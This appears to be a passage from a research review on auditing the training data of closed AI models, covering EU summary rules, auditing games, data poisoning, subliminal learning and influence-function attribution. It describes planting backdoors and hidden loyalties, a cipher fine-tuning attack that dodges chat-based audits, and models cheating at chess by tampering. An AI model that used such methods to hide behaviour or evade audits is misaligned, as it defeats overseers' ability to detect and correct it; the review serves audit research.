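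An auditor could not tell from either summary whether the page caused the advice, because a page's presence in the training data does not by itself show that it did. With GPT-6 Astra, the advice could also have come through synthetic data from GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6. OpenAI has published summaries for GPT-5.5 and one version of GPT-5.6, but the lab gave both the same low grades as GPT-6 Astra's.

### How the developers and the AI Office responded

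Blankvoort and colleagues report that Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv in early 2026 that they were working to understand the requirements, and that Mistral did not respond. All three have since published summaries, and OpenAI states on its help page that its summaries fulfill its obligations under Article 53(1)(d). The Apertus team met the researchers, accepted the problems the researchers had found and promised to take them into account.

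The AI Accountability Lab, citing Euractiv, says the AI Office is investigating whether developers have complied. The Commission's form tells developers to list the top 10% of domain names and gives "example.com" as a model, so a developer that names no domains has a weak case. It could defend describing kinds of site instead by citing the Commission's explanatory notice, which describes the domain list as a summary "in a summarised narrative form".

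### What a complete summary would leave out

Better enforcement could give auditors the Common Crawl versions and the domain lists, but not a list of individual works, because the Commission decided that this would go beyond a summary. The AI Office also will not check whether a developer used a particular work. In *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* (2025), the lawyers Scannell, Moore and Keaveny review the form and describe the result as transparent in aggregate but imprecise in detail.

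In the honey case, a complete summary could show that OpenAI had crawled the site, or that it had used a snapshot of Common Crawl containing the page. The auditor still wouldn't know whether OpenAI had filtered the page out before training, and would need other evidence that the summary was true.

A complete summary would also leave out much of what determines the model's advice. Developers don't have to report the proportions of their sources, and they only have to describe their reinforcement learning data in general terms. Two developers could truthfully give identical answers on the form even if one's model warned the parent against honey and the other's recommended it.

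## How much does knowing the data help to explain a model's behaviour?

If a developer handed over its whole corpus, an auditor could search it for the page that recommends honey for babies and count the other pages about infant health. This would answer the questions about presence and composition that public summaries leave open, but it might not explain why the model gives the advice. To study that problem, some researchers plant an unusual behaviour in a model and see what auditors need to discover it. Others change the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes.

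### Auditing games

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an auditing game, in which one team trained a hidden objective into a model and other teams tried to find out what it was. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a team with the model's weights and training data discovered the objective, while a team that could only send the model prompts through its API did not.

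The successful team had both the weights and the data, so the result can't show how much each contributed. The team could have succeeded by reading the training documents, studying the model's internal activity, or using clues from one to search the other. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), the game showed that sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into recognisable features, can recover a hidden objective. Asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

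Later work varies the auditor's tools while withholding the training data. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses. With ordinary chat, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which has a second model write many varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for inspecting the model's internal activity did less well.

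Access to the weights did not guarantee success here, which makes it a little more likely that the training data mattered in the original game. But the agent often failed to use good evidence from its tools, and a team of human experts might learn much more from the weights.

### Separating the data from the model

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, did separate the two. Some companies let customers fine-tune their models, which can be used to remove the models' safeguards. The researchers collected 13 fine-tuned models, eight harmful and five harmless, and had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the danger of each from 0 to 10. They ran 20 audits of each model with each set of tools. In the table, AUC is the chance that an audit of a harmful model gives a higher rating than an audit of a harmless one.

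| What the auditor could use | AUC | Audits of harmful models that raised the alarm, at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the model before and after fine-tuning | 0.563 | 1.4% |
| The fine-tuning data | 0.849 | 23.1% |
| Both | 0.788 | 20.3% |
| Both, and a safety test the auditor could adapt | 0.865 | 47.7% |
| All of these, summaries of the whole dataset and the ability to run code | 0.811 | 56.2% |

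Reading the data was far more useful than questioning the models, mainly because it showed the auditor what to ask. In one attack, the model learned a cipher from its fine-tuning data and gave harmful answers only to requests written in that cipher. An auditor who could only chat with the model would have had to guess the cipher, but the auditing agent worked it out from three training examples. It then encoded a question about making a bomb and decoded the model's dangerous reply.

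Surprisingly, the auditor did worse with both sources than with the data alone. Egler and colleagues found that an auditor with more ways to test a model also found small safety lapses in harmless models and rated those lapses too severely. When a supervising agent reviewed ten separate audits, the AUC with both sources rose to 0.843, so erratic individual audits probably explain much of the drop.

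The false-positive rates come from only 100 audits of five harmless models, so a rate of 1% means one false positive. A pretraining corpus is also too large for an agent to go through, unlike a fine-tuning dataset. Even with the small fine-tuning datasets, reading a few examples often failed to expose the attack when only 1% of the data was harmful. Summaries of every part of the dataset solved that problem.

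Lamerton and Roger found a similar gap between reading the training data and questioning the model. They trained models to encourage extreme acts, including political violence, when a user's views suggested that this would help one particular politician. Five standard ways of questioning the models never exposed this loyalty unless the auditor already knew who the politician was, and even then the highest success rate was 17%. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each of several training sets and score how worrying each conversation was. When 12.5% of the data had been planted to instil the loyalty, five of the seven conversations with the top score were planted. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at about 3% it was one of three.

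These samples are tiny. At the highest of those rates, 100 random conversations would contain about 12 planted ones, so the monitor gave its top score to fewer than half of the planted ones. Conversations that urge people towards terrorism are also much easier to recognise than a friendly page about honey.

### A few documents among millions

The planted data in these experiments made up at least 1% of the dataset. In pretraining, a far smaller share can be enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern wrote normally until the trigger appeared,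 then produced gibberish. A hidden response to a trigger is called a backdoor.

A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

An auditor who read a random sample would almost certainly miss them. If a share *p* of the documents is poisoned and the auditor reads *n*, then

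chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, *p* would be about 1 in 620,000, and the auditor would have to read about 1.9 million documents for a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, the auditor would have to read about 71 million, though we can't tell from this experiment whether 250 poisoned documents would still be enough at that scale. A program could scan the whole corpus instead, and random tokens would stand out. But the auditor has to tell the program what to look for, and a page with bad advice about honey looks much like thousands of harmless pages.

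The number 250 does not apply to every behaviour. Ordinary text never contains the trigger, so nothing else in the corpus teaches the model a different response to it. More complicated behaviours seem to need more examples. Lamerton and Roger planted a simple trigger phrase with fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty to a politician took a dataset of about 60,000. Later training can also weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the effect slowly faded as they continued training on clean text.

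A model that recommends honey to any parent who asks has no trigger, so the bad pages would have to outweigh the medical advice elsewhere in the corpus. An auditor can't work out from the poisoning experiments how many pages that would take, but the experiments do show that a page can't be ruled out as a cause just because it is a small share of the corpus.

### Data with no visible connection to the behaviour

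Sometimes an auditor could read every relevant document and still see nothing wrong. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a trait through data that has nothing to do with it. *Mechanist* (2026) sets out the standard experiment:

1. Researchers give a model, called the teacher, some trait, such as a preference for owls.
2. The teacher writes something unrelated, such as sequences of numbers.
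3. The researchers throw out anything badly formatted or possibly connected with the trait.
4. They fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the model the teacher came from, on what remains.
5. They test whether the student has acquired the trait.

The student comes to prefer owls too. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that in the original experiments the preference transferred when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when they came from different ones, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

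Dubiński and colleagues then showed that more complicated traits can pass between models in this way. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student only on the teacher's number sequences. The student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. A student trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before training. Students trained on numbers from teachers that didn't cheat tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games.

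The students never did as well as their teachers, and the results depended heavily on the set-up. In several experiments, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to 32 possible next tokens, which contain far more information than the text. An auditor who received only the text of such a dataset would be missing some of what the student learned from.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports the same effect with faithful paraphrases in ordinary language, a more common kind of training data than numbers. A keyword search would find nothing in them. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found that a trait can also pass through the scores that one language model, acting as a judge, gives to a student model's answers. Because the student writes its own text, an auditor would need the scores, and probably the judge as well.

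This matters for frontier models because developers increasingly train them on other models' output. Outsiders don't know whether any of the three earlier OpenAI models that wrote synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra shares a base model with it. If one does, it could have passed on a habit through text that looks harmless. The experiments above did not test bad medical advice, so this is not a likely explanation for the honey, but an auditor can't rule it out.

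Some defences are promising. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), researchers can expose the trait by comparing the model's internal activity before and after training, but an auditor needs the model as well as the data to do this. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that identifies and blocks such transfers without making the student worse at its task, though the method has been shown to work only for preferences for animals.

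### One corpus, many models

An auditor who understood every document in the training data still would not know how the finished model behaves, because the same data can produce many different models. Cen and Alur call this problem underspecification and note that these models can differ in accuracy, fairness and how well they handle unfamiliar inputs. Even the random weights a model starts with can make a difference. Cen and Alur think strict rules about what training data must look like would be easy to get around for the same reason.

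Facebook's News Feed is an example of how a design decision can affect a system's behaviour. Around 2017, one of the formulas for ranking posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which unintentionally promoted emotional content. An auditor could have read every post without discovering the weighting. The closest equivalent in a chatbot is the scoring rule in reinforcement learning, which could reward short, confident answers to worried parents.

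Cen and Alur still see a use for audits of training data. If the data badly under-represents a group of people, for example, an auditor has reason to test how the model treats them.

### Experiments on public corpora

Researchers can test how a set of suspect documents affects a model by training one version with the documents and one without. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed frontier model, but they can with a smaller model and a public corpus.

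O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. In the stricter version, they deleted all the flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the milder version, for the last stage of training, they used a classifier to choose which flagged documents to keep. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens.

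The filtered models did no better than guessing on one test of the dangerous knowledge, and their general abilities did not suffer. The knowledge was also hard to restore, even with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the removed subjects.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour instead of knowledge. They varied what the corpus contained about AI systems, then gave the models scenarios with two options. In one, the model chose whether to make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The figures show how often each model, before any post-training, chose the misaligned option.

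| Training data | Questions matched by added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| With most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| With added documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| With added documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the training data. The documents about good behaviour had a large effect even on questions they weren't written for, but the documents about bad behaviour had no effect on such questions.

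Post-training changed the order, and the model that had trained on extra documents about AI behaving badly chose the misaligned option less often than the model trained on ordinary web text. An auditor who compared only the two pretraining corpora would have predicted the opposite. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier for post-training to correct.

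Timing mattered too. Documents about good behaviour that the team added only in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well as ten times as many spread throughout pretraining (after post-training, 15.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 13.2%). To predict a document's effect, an auditor would therefore need to know when it was used in training, and an inventory of the corpus may not record that.

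### From open models to closed ones

An auditor can use these experiments to decide what to look for in a closed model. They show that removing a narrow subject from the training data can remove the model's knowledge of it, and that stories about AI in the data can affect how a model acts. Tice and colleagues' results make it plausible that the mix of pretraining data improved GPT-6 Astra's alignment, as OpenAI claims, but they can't confirm it while OpenAI keeps the mix secret.

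O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers mention filtering harmful content out of their pretraining data, but none states precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the results. An auditor can't apply the findings about one filter to another whose rules are secret.

How far the comparison applies also depends on the kind of behaviour. Other researchers who filtered toxic text out of training data sometimes produced models that were easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. They proposed this hypothesis to explain conflicting results but did not test it directly.

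The honey advice falls somewhere between the two. Getting it right requires one precise fact, that babies under a year old should not have honey, and the habit of checking a child's age before recommending a remedy. A filter could even cause the problem. Honey can give babies botulism, and the toxin behind that disease is also a potential weapon, so a strict word filter might delete pages that explain the danger. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters removed a lot of text and may have had effects that standard tests miss.

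The advice might not come from the training data. Filtered models still answered questions about the removed subjects when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Similarly, a chatbot that searches the web could find the honey page and repeat it to the parent. An auditor should therefore test the model with its search tool switched off before attributing the advice to the training data.

Model size and training methods are the remaining obstacles. Both teams used models with 6.9 billion parameters, far smaller and less capable than frontier models. O'Brien and colleagues did not fine-tune theirs to follow instructions, and Tice and colleagues left out reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, a method frontier developers now use heavily. Tice and colleagues also could not afford to repeat each training run with different random seeds, so some of the smaller differences,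 such as the rise from 45% to 51%, may be due to chance.

### Could other resources replace access to the data?

If a developer won't share its corpus, an auditor might ask for other resources, such as more queries or deeper access to the model. Goyal and colleagues measured how far such resources can replace one another. They varied how much of the model's internal activity the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how much computing power it had. Their term "data" refers to the queries, not the training corpus. For each combination, they trained a small neural network to carry out the audit and recorded how well it did.

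The best combination depended on the task. When the task was to estimate how differently a simple classifier treats two groups of people, more queries and a larger auditing network helped most. Seeing inside the model added little, because the answer is a difference between two averages of its outputs. Another task, detecting a developer who secretly swaps the model's response to one input for its response to another, required internal access. An auditor who saw only the classifier's final decisions did no better than guessing, however many queries they made.

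The third task, detecting lies by four open language models, is closer to an audit of a chatbot. The average AUC was 0.90 with 3,000 example conversations and no internal access, 0.92 with only 100 conversations and one layer of internal activity, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and that layer. Extra conversations could therefore make up for most of the missing access, but usually not all of it. The detectors also generalised poorly. With the most conversations and full access, the AUC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on to 0.67 on other kinds, and more conversations sometimes made this worse.

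Measuring how often a model recommends honey for babies resembles the fairness task, so an auditor could do it well with enough queries. None of the three tasks, however, involved explaining why a model behaves as it does. Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to the training data, though they list it among the resources that researchers could study in the same way. Such a study would require models whose training data and hidden behaviours are both known, so researchers would probably have to train them for the purpose.

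## How is a model's behaviour traced back to its training data?

Training data attribution estimates how much a measure of a model's behaviour, *f*, would change if the developer retrained the model without a set of suspect pages, *S*. It uses the existing model, so the auditor does not have to retrain it.

The answer depends on how the auditor chooses *f* and *S*. Usually *f* is the loss or log-probability of one particular output, such as the sentence that recommends a spoonful of honey, and *S* is a single document. If the corpus contains thirty copies of that document, removing one leaves 29 others with the same advice, so each copy can have an effect near zero even if removing all thirty would change the model's output. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that adding up the scores of single documents does not give the effect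 of the group. They also warn that removing a document, giving it less weight and changing the whole mix of data are separate interventions, and that an auditor who estimates the effect of one learns little about the others.

### Retraining, similarity and gradients

The most direct method is to retrain the model many times on random subsets of the data and compare the results. If the honey advice appeared in 60% of the models trained on a particular page and 55% of the rest, the page's average effect would be about five percentage points. Cheng and colleagues describe a version called datamodels, in which researchers trained over 100,000 networks and fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's behaviour from the items in its training set. Nobody could do this with a frontier model, but researchers can retrain small models to get a true answer, then use it to check methods that need less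 computation.

Similarity search takes much less computation. The auditor runs the model's answer and every training document through a neural network, records the internal activity for each as a list of numbers, and looks for the documents whose lists are closest to the answer's. The network can be the audited model or a separate embedding model, which is built to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. A simpler version uses BM25, a standard search-engine formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

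All these searches find similar documents, which are not necessarily influential ones. A leaflet that warns parents never to give honey to a baby has almost the same vocabulary as the bad advice, but it taught the model the opposite. Cheng and colleagues cite work on image classifiers in which similarity search found training images that looked more like the query than the ones datamodels found, but was worse at predicting the effect of removing them.

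OLMoTrace, a tool released in 2025 for the open OLMo models, is an extreme case of text matching. It searches trillions of training tokens for passages that appear word for word in the model's output, which is possible because OLMo's corpus is public. This is useful for checking whether a model is quoting something, but it does not measure influence. If OLMoTrace found a page containing the model's exact sentence about honey, that would not show that the model would have answered differently without the page. The tool would also miss a forum that gave the same advice in other words.

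Gradient methods try to estimate how removing training data would change a model's behaviour, without retraining the model. Cheng and colleagues considered them the most likely route to practical attribution for large models, and most research since then has built on these methods.

### The influence function

The best-known gradient method is the influence function, which comes from statistics. It asks how far the model's weights would move if one training item counted slightly less, and what that movement would do to the model's answer. For a training set of *n* items, the estimated effect of removing item *z* is

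change in the answer's loss ≈ (1/*n*) × *g*(answer)ᵀ × *H*⁻¹ × *g*(*z*).

The formula has three parts:

- The query gradient, *g*(answer), has one number for each weight in the model. Each number gives the rate at which the loss on the honey answer would change if that weight rose slightly.
- The training gradient, *g*(*z*), contains the same information for the loss on the training item. It shows which weights the item pulls on, and how hard.
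- The Hessian, *H*, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights move. Where the curve is steep, the rest of the corpus holds a weight firmly in place. Multiplying by the inverse, *H*⁻¹, converts an item's pull into the distance the weights would move without it.

A toy model has two weights and 1,000 training items. The query gradient is (2, 1). The curvature is 10 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, and the weights do not interact, so *H*⁻¹ multiplies the first number of a gradient by 0.1 and the second by 2.

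| Training item | Its gradient | Score without the Hessian | Score with the Hessian | Estimated change in loss if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-remedies page | (3, 0) | 6 | 0.6 | +0.0006 |
| Forum post | (0, 2) | 2 | 4 | +0.004 |
| Paediatric leaflet | (1, −1) | 1 | −1.8 | −0.0018 |

The forum post's score is 2 × 0.1 × 0 + 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. Dividing by 1,000 gives a rise in loss of 0.004, so removing the post would make the honey answer about 0.4% less probable. The home-remedies page has a gradient closer in direction to the query's, but it acts on a weight that the other items strongly constrain, so removing the page would change little. The leaflet's score changes sign once the calculation includes the Hessian, so removing the leaflet would make the honey answer more likely.

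The formula makes assumptions that do not hold for language models. One is that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, where the surface curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that developers rarely train neural networks that far, and that the usual mathematical fixes change what the formula estimates. The formula also uses only the final weights. According to Cheng and colleagues, it therefore cannot distinguish removing an item early in training from removing it late, and it does not properly apply to models trained in several stages, which includes every frontier model.

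### Fitting a corpus into an index

A model with seven billion weights has a Hessian with 49 quintillion entries, far too many to store, so every practical method approximates it or leaves it out. GradSim ignores the Hessian and compares gradients. TrackStar estimates the curvature from the gradients themselves. K-FAC approximates each layer's part of the Hessian with much smaller tables, and a refinement called EK-FAC corrects some of its errors.

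The training gradients are a bigger obstacle. Each has as many numbers as the model has weights, and the auditor needs one for every item in the corpus. Researchers shrink them by random projection, which multiplies each gradient by a fixed table of random numbers to get a much shorter list. Gradients that point in similar directions usually still do afterwards. The developer computes and stores a short list for every training item once, then computes one more for each query and compares it with the stored ones.

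Cheng and colleagues estimate that building such an index would take roughly as much computing as one pass of training. In their example, each of 60 billion sequences of text gets a list of 16,384 numbers:

60,000,000,000 × 16,384 ≈ 983,000,000,000,000.

At one byte per number, that is about a petabyte, or a million gigabytes. Two bytes per number would double it to about two petabytes, and a large AI company can afford to store either amount.

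An accurate index might have to be larger. Li, Le and colleagues (*LoRIF*, 2026) found that attribution improves steadily as the compressed gradients get longer. Their method treats the compressed gradient for each layer as a grid of numbers and approximates it by multiplying one column by one row. A grid of 100 by 100 then needs 200 stored numbers instead of 10,000, so the researchers could use much larger grids. They indexed 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus. In the most accurate setting, the index was about 1.4 terabytes and the system answered 1,000 queries in 14 minutes. At the same size per example, an index of 60 billion sequences would be about 23 petabytes.

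Compression also reduces accuracy. The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers remove random subsets of the data, retrain, and calculate the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in the model's outputs, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, EK-FAC reached an LDS of 0.39 but took 20 hours to process 487 queries because it recomputed the training gradients. Li and colleagues' method reached 0.34 in under five minutes, not counting the time to build the index.

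Grosse and colleagues first applied influence functions to large language models in 2023, recomputing training gradients for each batch of queries. In 2024, TrackStar stored compressed gradients that many queries could share. Sindlinger and colleagues mention a 2025 study on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Li and colleagues reached 70 billion in 2026, but only for fine-tuning data, and they leave tests at the scale of real pretraining to future work. *STRIDE* (2026) examined pretraining data for models with up to 1.38 billion parameters, trained on up to 18.2 billion tokens, which is less than 0.2% of the text OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra. It processed the largest model in 9.9 hours and checked its scores against retraining on 256 subsets.

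*dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for attribution, runs on average 3.2 times faster than the fastest earlier libraries. In 2024, Cheng and colleagues expected efficient and accurate attribution for frontier models to take two to five years, a range that began in mid-2026. So far, published methods have improved more in efficiency than in accuracy.

### Finding the examples behind emergent misalignment

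Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example can make it misbehave in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. After training on wrong advice about cars, for instance, a model may give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Emergent misalignment is a good test for attribution methods because fine-tuning takes little compute, so researchers can remove the examples a method identifies as the cause, train again and see whether the model behaves better.

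In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. They then asked it 44 questions, ten times each, and another model judged about 45% of the answers to be misaligned. To form the attribution query, they weighted the gradient of each answer by how far its score was above or below the average for the same question. This focused the query on what made an answer harmful, rather than on what all the answers shared, such as being in English. They tried different ways of choosing which 20% of the examples to remove, and for each one retrained the model 12 times with different seeds and data orders.

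| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The 20% with the most influence | about 40% |
| The 20% with the least influence | almost 55% |
| The 20% that a safety classifier rated most harmful | little change |
| The 20% that the classifier rated least harmful | about 47% |

All the examples were bad advice, so the differences show that some bad advice does more damage than the rest. The classifier, WildGuard, rates how harmful a text looks, and this predicted the text's effect on a model less well than influence scores did. In a further test with equal parts good and bad advice, WildGuard identified the bad advice almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 against 0.9171 for influence scores, but filtering by influence changed the model's behaviour at least as much as filtering by WildGuard did.

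Removing the most influential fifth of the data had only a modest effect. 40% of answers were still misaligned, because the remaining examples trained much the same behaviour. Training on only 5% of the examples gave misalignment rates from about 20% to 60%, depending on which examples the team chose. An auditor therefore should not treat the top-ranked examples as the whole cause, or the low-ranked ones as harmless.

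Paulo and colleagues also compared models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families. Scores computed on one model helped filter data for another, but not as well as the second model's own scores. This limits what an auditor could learn about a closed model by running attribution on an open one, even with the right data.

The choice of query matters as much as the choice of method. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a fine-tuned model whose answer recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. An ordinary influence function traced the answer to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and dining. The paper's alternative replaces the query gradient with the gradient of an internal signal that tracks a trait, here a pattern of activity associated with "evil" answers. It pointed to examples about conspiracy theories,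 crime and historical oppression.

The team tested both methods on four fine-tuning datasets, each half good and half bad. One contained medical advice, some of it as dangerous as telling a diabetic patient to skip insulin. Removing the examples blamed by either method made the retrained models less evil, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions. (The two studies have two authors in common, so they are not fully independent.)

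A shortcut called Vector Filter scores each example by how strongly it activates the trait's internal signal, without using gradients. It processed 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for an influence function. The researchers also tried it on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning on the full English set raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. However, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely when the bad examples were mistakes in maths problems, which have no obvious connection with evil.

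Removing whole documents can also be too crude. Matlin and colleagues discuss a 2025 experiment in which researchers ranked documents by their influence on the toxic output of a 160-million-parameter model. Removing the top 10% reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing the top 50% reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The scores did not reliably separate toxic passages from common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers corrected for this and discouraged the model from learning roughly 2% of the tokens, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten. Whole-document removal could pose the same problem for a long parenting page with one bad sentence about honey.

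### Does the ranking survive another training run?

Fine-tuning takes few steps, and errors accumulate over longer training. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested a method called MAGIC in *MathaMAGICal*. MAGIC follows each item's effect through every training step instead of relying on the final weights. They trained small models on web text mixed with arithmetic, then measured how well MAGIC predicted the effect of removing 512-token blocks.

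Over a complete run of about 30,500 steps, 45% of the scores grew too large for the computer to represent. When the team capped them, the LDS was 0.17 to 0.22, which was statistically indistinguishable from chance. Over stretches of 100 steps in a model with 152 million parameters, the LDS was 0.86 to 0.99. The method therefore works well over short stretches, but an auditor would need a saved copy of the model from the start of each stretch, along with the exact data and settings used during it.

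Even an accurate ranking may apply to only one training run. Lee and colleagues ranked the same blocks in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers (the algorithms that adjust the weights), and the rankings barely correlated (−0.01 to 0.09). Patterns for whole types of data did repeat. For example, solved arithmetic problems were consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. When they removed all the solved problems from a later stage of training, the model got none of 200 test questions right, compared with 148 when they removed random blocks. The solved problems were in the same format as the test, which probably exaggerates their importance. The results still suggest that an auditor would get a more stable answer by asking about parenting forums in general than about one page.

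The order of training data alone can change an item's influence score. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and swapped the positions of two images in the training order. Existing methods scored one of the images high when it came first and much lower when it came second. Panda and colleagues propose measuring an item's influence by how easily a statistical test could distinguish models trained with it from models trained without it, which is close to membership inference.

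The average effect of removing a training item can mislead because it hides how much the effect varies between training runs. Suppose that removing one item always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by one point in a tenth of runs and has no effect in the rest, so the averages are equal. Someone who retrains once would do better to remove the first item, but someone who retrains many times and keeps the best model would do better to remove the second. A developer that releases a single model can report what happened in its own run, while a regulator may care more about the data's usual effect.

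Some of the error comes from using the wrong formula for the training method. Methods that follow the training process have usually assumed plain gradient descent, but most developers use an optimizer called AdamW, which also takes past steps into account. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derived a version for AdamW and compared both versions with the results of removing items from a single training step. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the AdamW version raised the correlation with those results from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate tested (the rate sets how far the weights move at each step). At the highest learning rate, the correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.28. An auditor would therefore need the developer's training settings as well as its data to know how far to trust a score.

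### What do the top-ranked documents contain?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the documents a person would expect. They removed from the training data every sentence they could find with a particular grammatical pattern, or with both names in a fact such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland". They trained small GPT-2-style models with and without those sentences and kept the test items that only the full model got right. A good method should trace these items to the removed sentences.

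For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked results had the right pattern, compared with at most 30% for reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", and at most 35% for facts. BM25, a keyword-search method, found the reflexives every time. For the model trained on Wikipedia, two-thirds of the top results for facts mentioned only one of the two names. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23."

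These results are not all mistakes. Removing the relevant sentences lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%, on facts that its corpus covered, so it had apparently learned many of them from less direct evidence. "The boy hurt his knee" could also help a model learn to use "himself". In the honey case, an influence function might therefore return pages about babies or about honey, but few about both. The auditor would struggle to tell whether the method had failed or the model had pieced the advice together from such pages. The experiment used small models with one seed each, and Sindlinger and colleagues expect larger models to draw on more abstract similarities.

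### How far do the methods agree?

If different methods traced a behaviour to the same documents, an auditor could have more confidence in each method. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language* (November 2026), Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods based on gradients, the model's internal activity, separate embedding models or word overlap. They fine-tuned seven models, with up to eight billion parameters, on each of five datasets and used every method to rank 1,000 training documents.

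The correlation between the rankings from gradient methods and embedding methods was negligible. Even plain gradient comparison and the influence function, which differ only in the Hessian, ranked the full set of documents quite differently. Kowal and colleagues had found somewhat more agreement among gradient methods, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.45 between ordinary influence functions and Concept Influence on three of their four datasets.

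Schoenegger and Roth also tried an easier test. Given two documents, they used one method's scores to predict which of the two another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods were of the same kind. For methods of different kinds, it passed 65% only when word overlap was paired with embeddings. Both of those measure similarity between texts, so one would expect them to agree most. An auditor who wants to narrow down a corpus with a method that needs little compute before applying one that needs more would therefore do better with two methods of the same kind, although no gradient-based method runs on very little compute.

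The study did not check any ranking against retraining, so it does not show which methods are right. But two unrelated rankings cannot both accurately predict what retraining would do. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report the one that supports their claim. A developer and an auditor who disagreed about the honey page could each find a ranking in their favour, unless they agreed on the method and the query before running it.

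## Could an outside auditor put attribution queries to a closed model?

To measure influence, an auditor needs the training corpus or an index built from it. An outsider has neither, but the developer could run the search for them. In an attribution query, the auditor submits something the model wrote, such as advice to give a baby honey, and the developer's system returns the training items it estimates had the most influence on that output.

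### A proposal for auditor access

Cheng and colleagues suggested in 2024 that governments could require developers to let qualified external auditors run attribution queries. An auditor would trace a bad answer back to a few training items instead of examining the whole corpus. The short proposal leaves most of the design open. They note that the system would have to protect trade secrets and give auditors secure access, but don't specify who would qualify or how many queries they could make.

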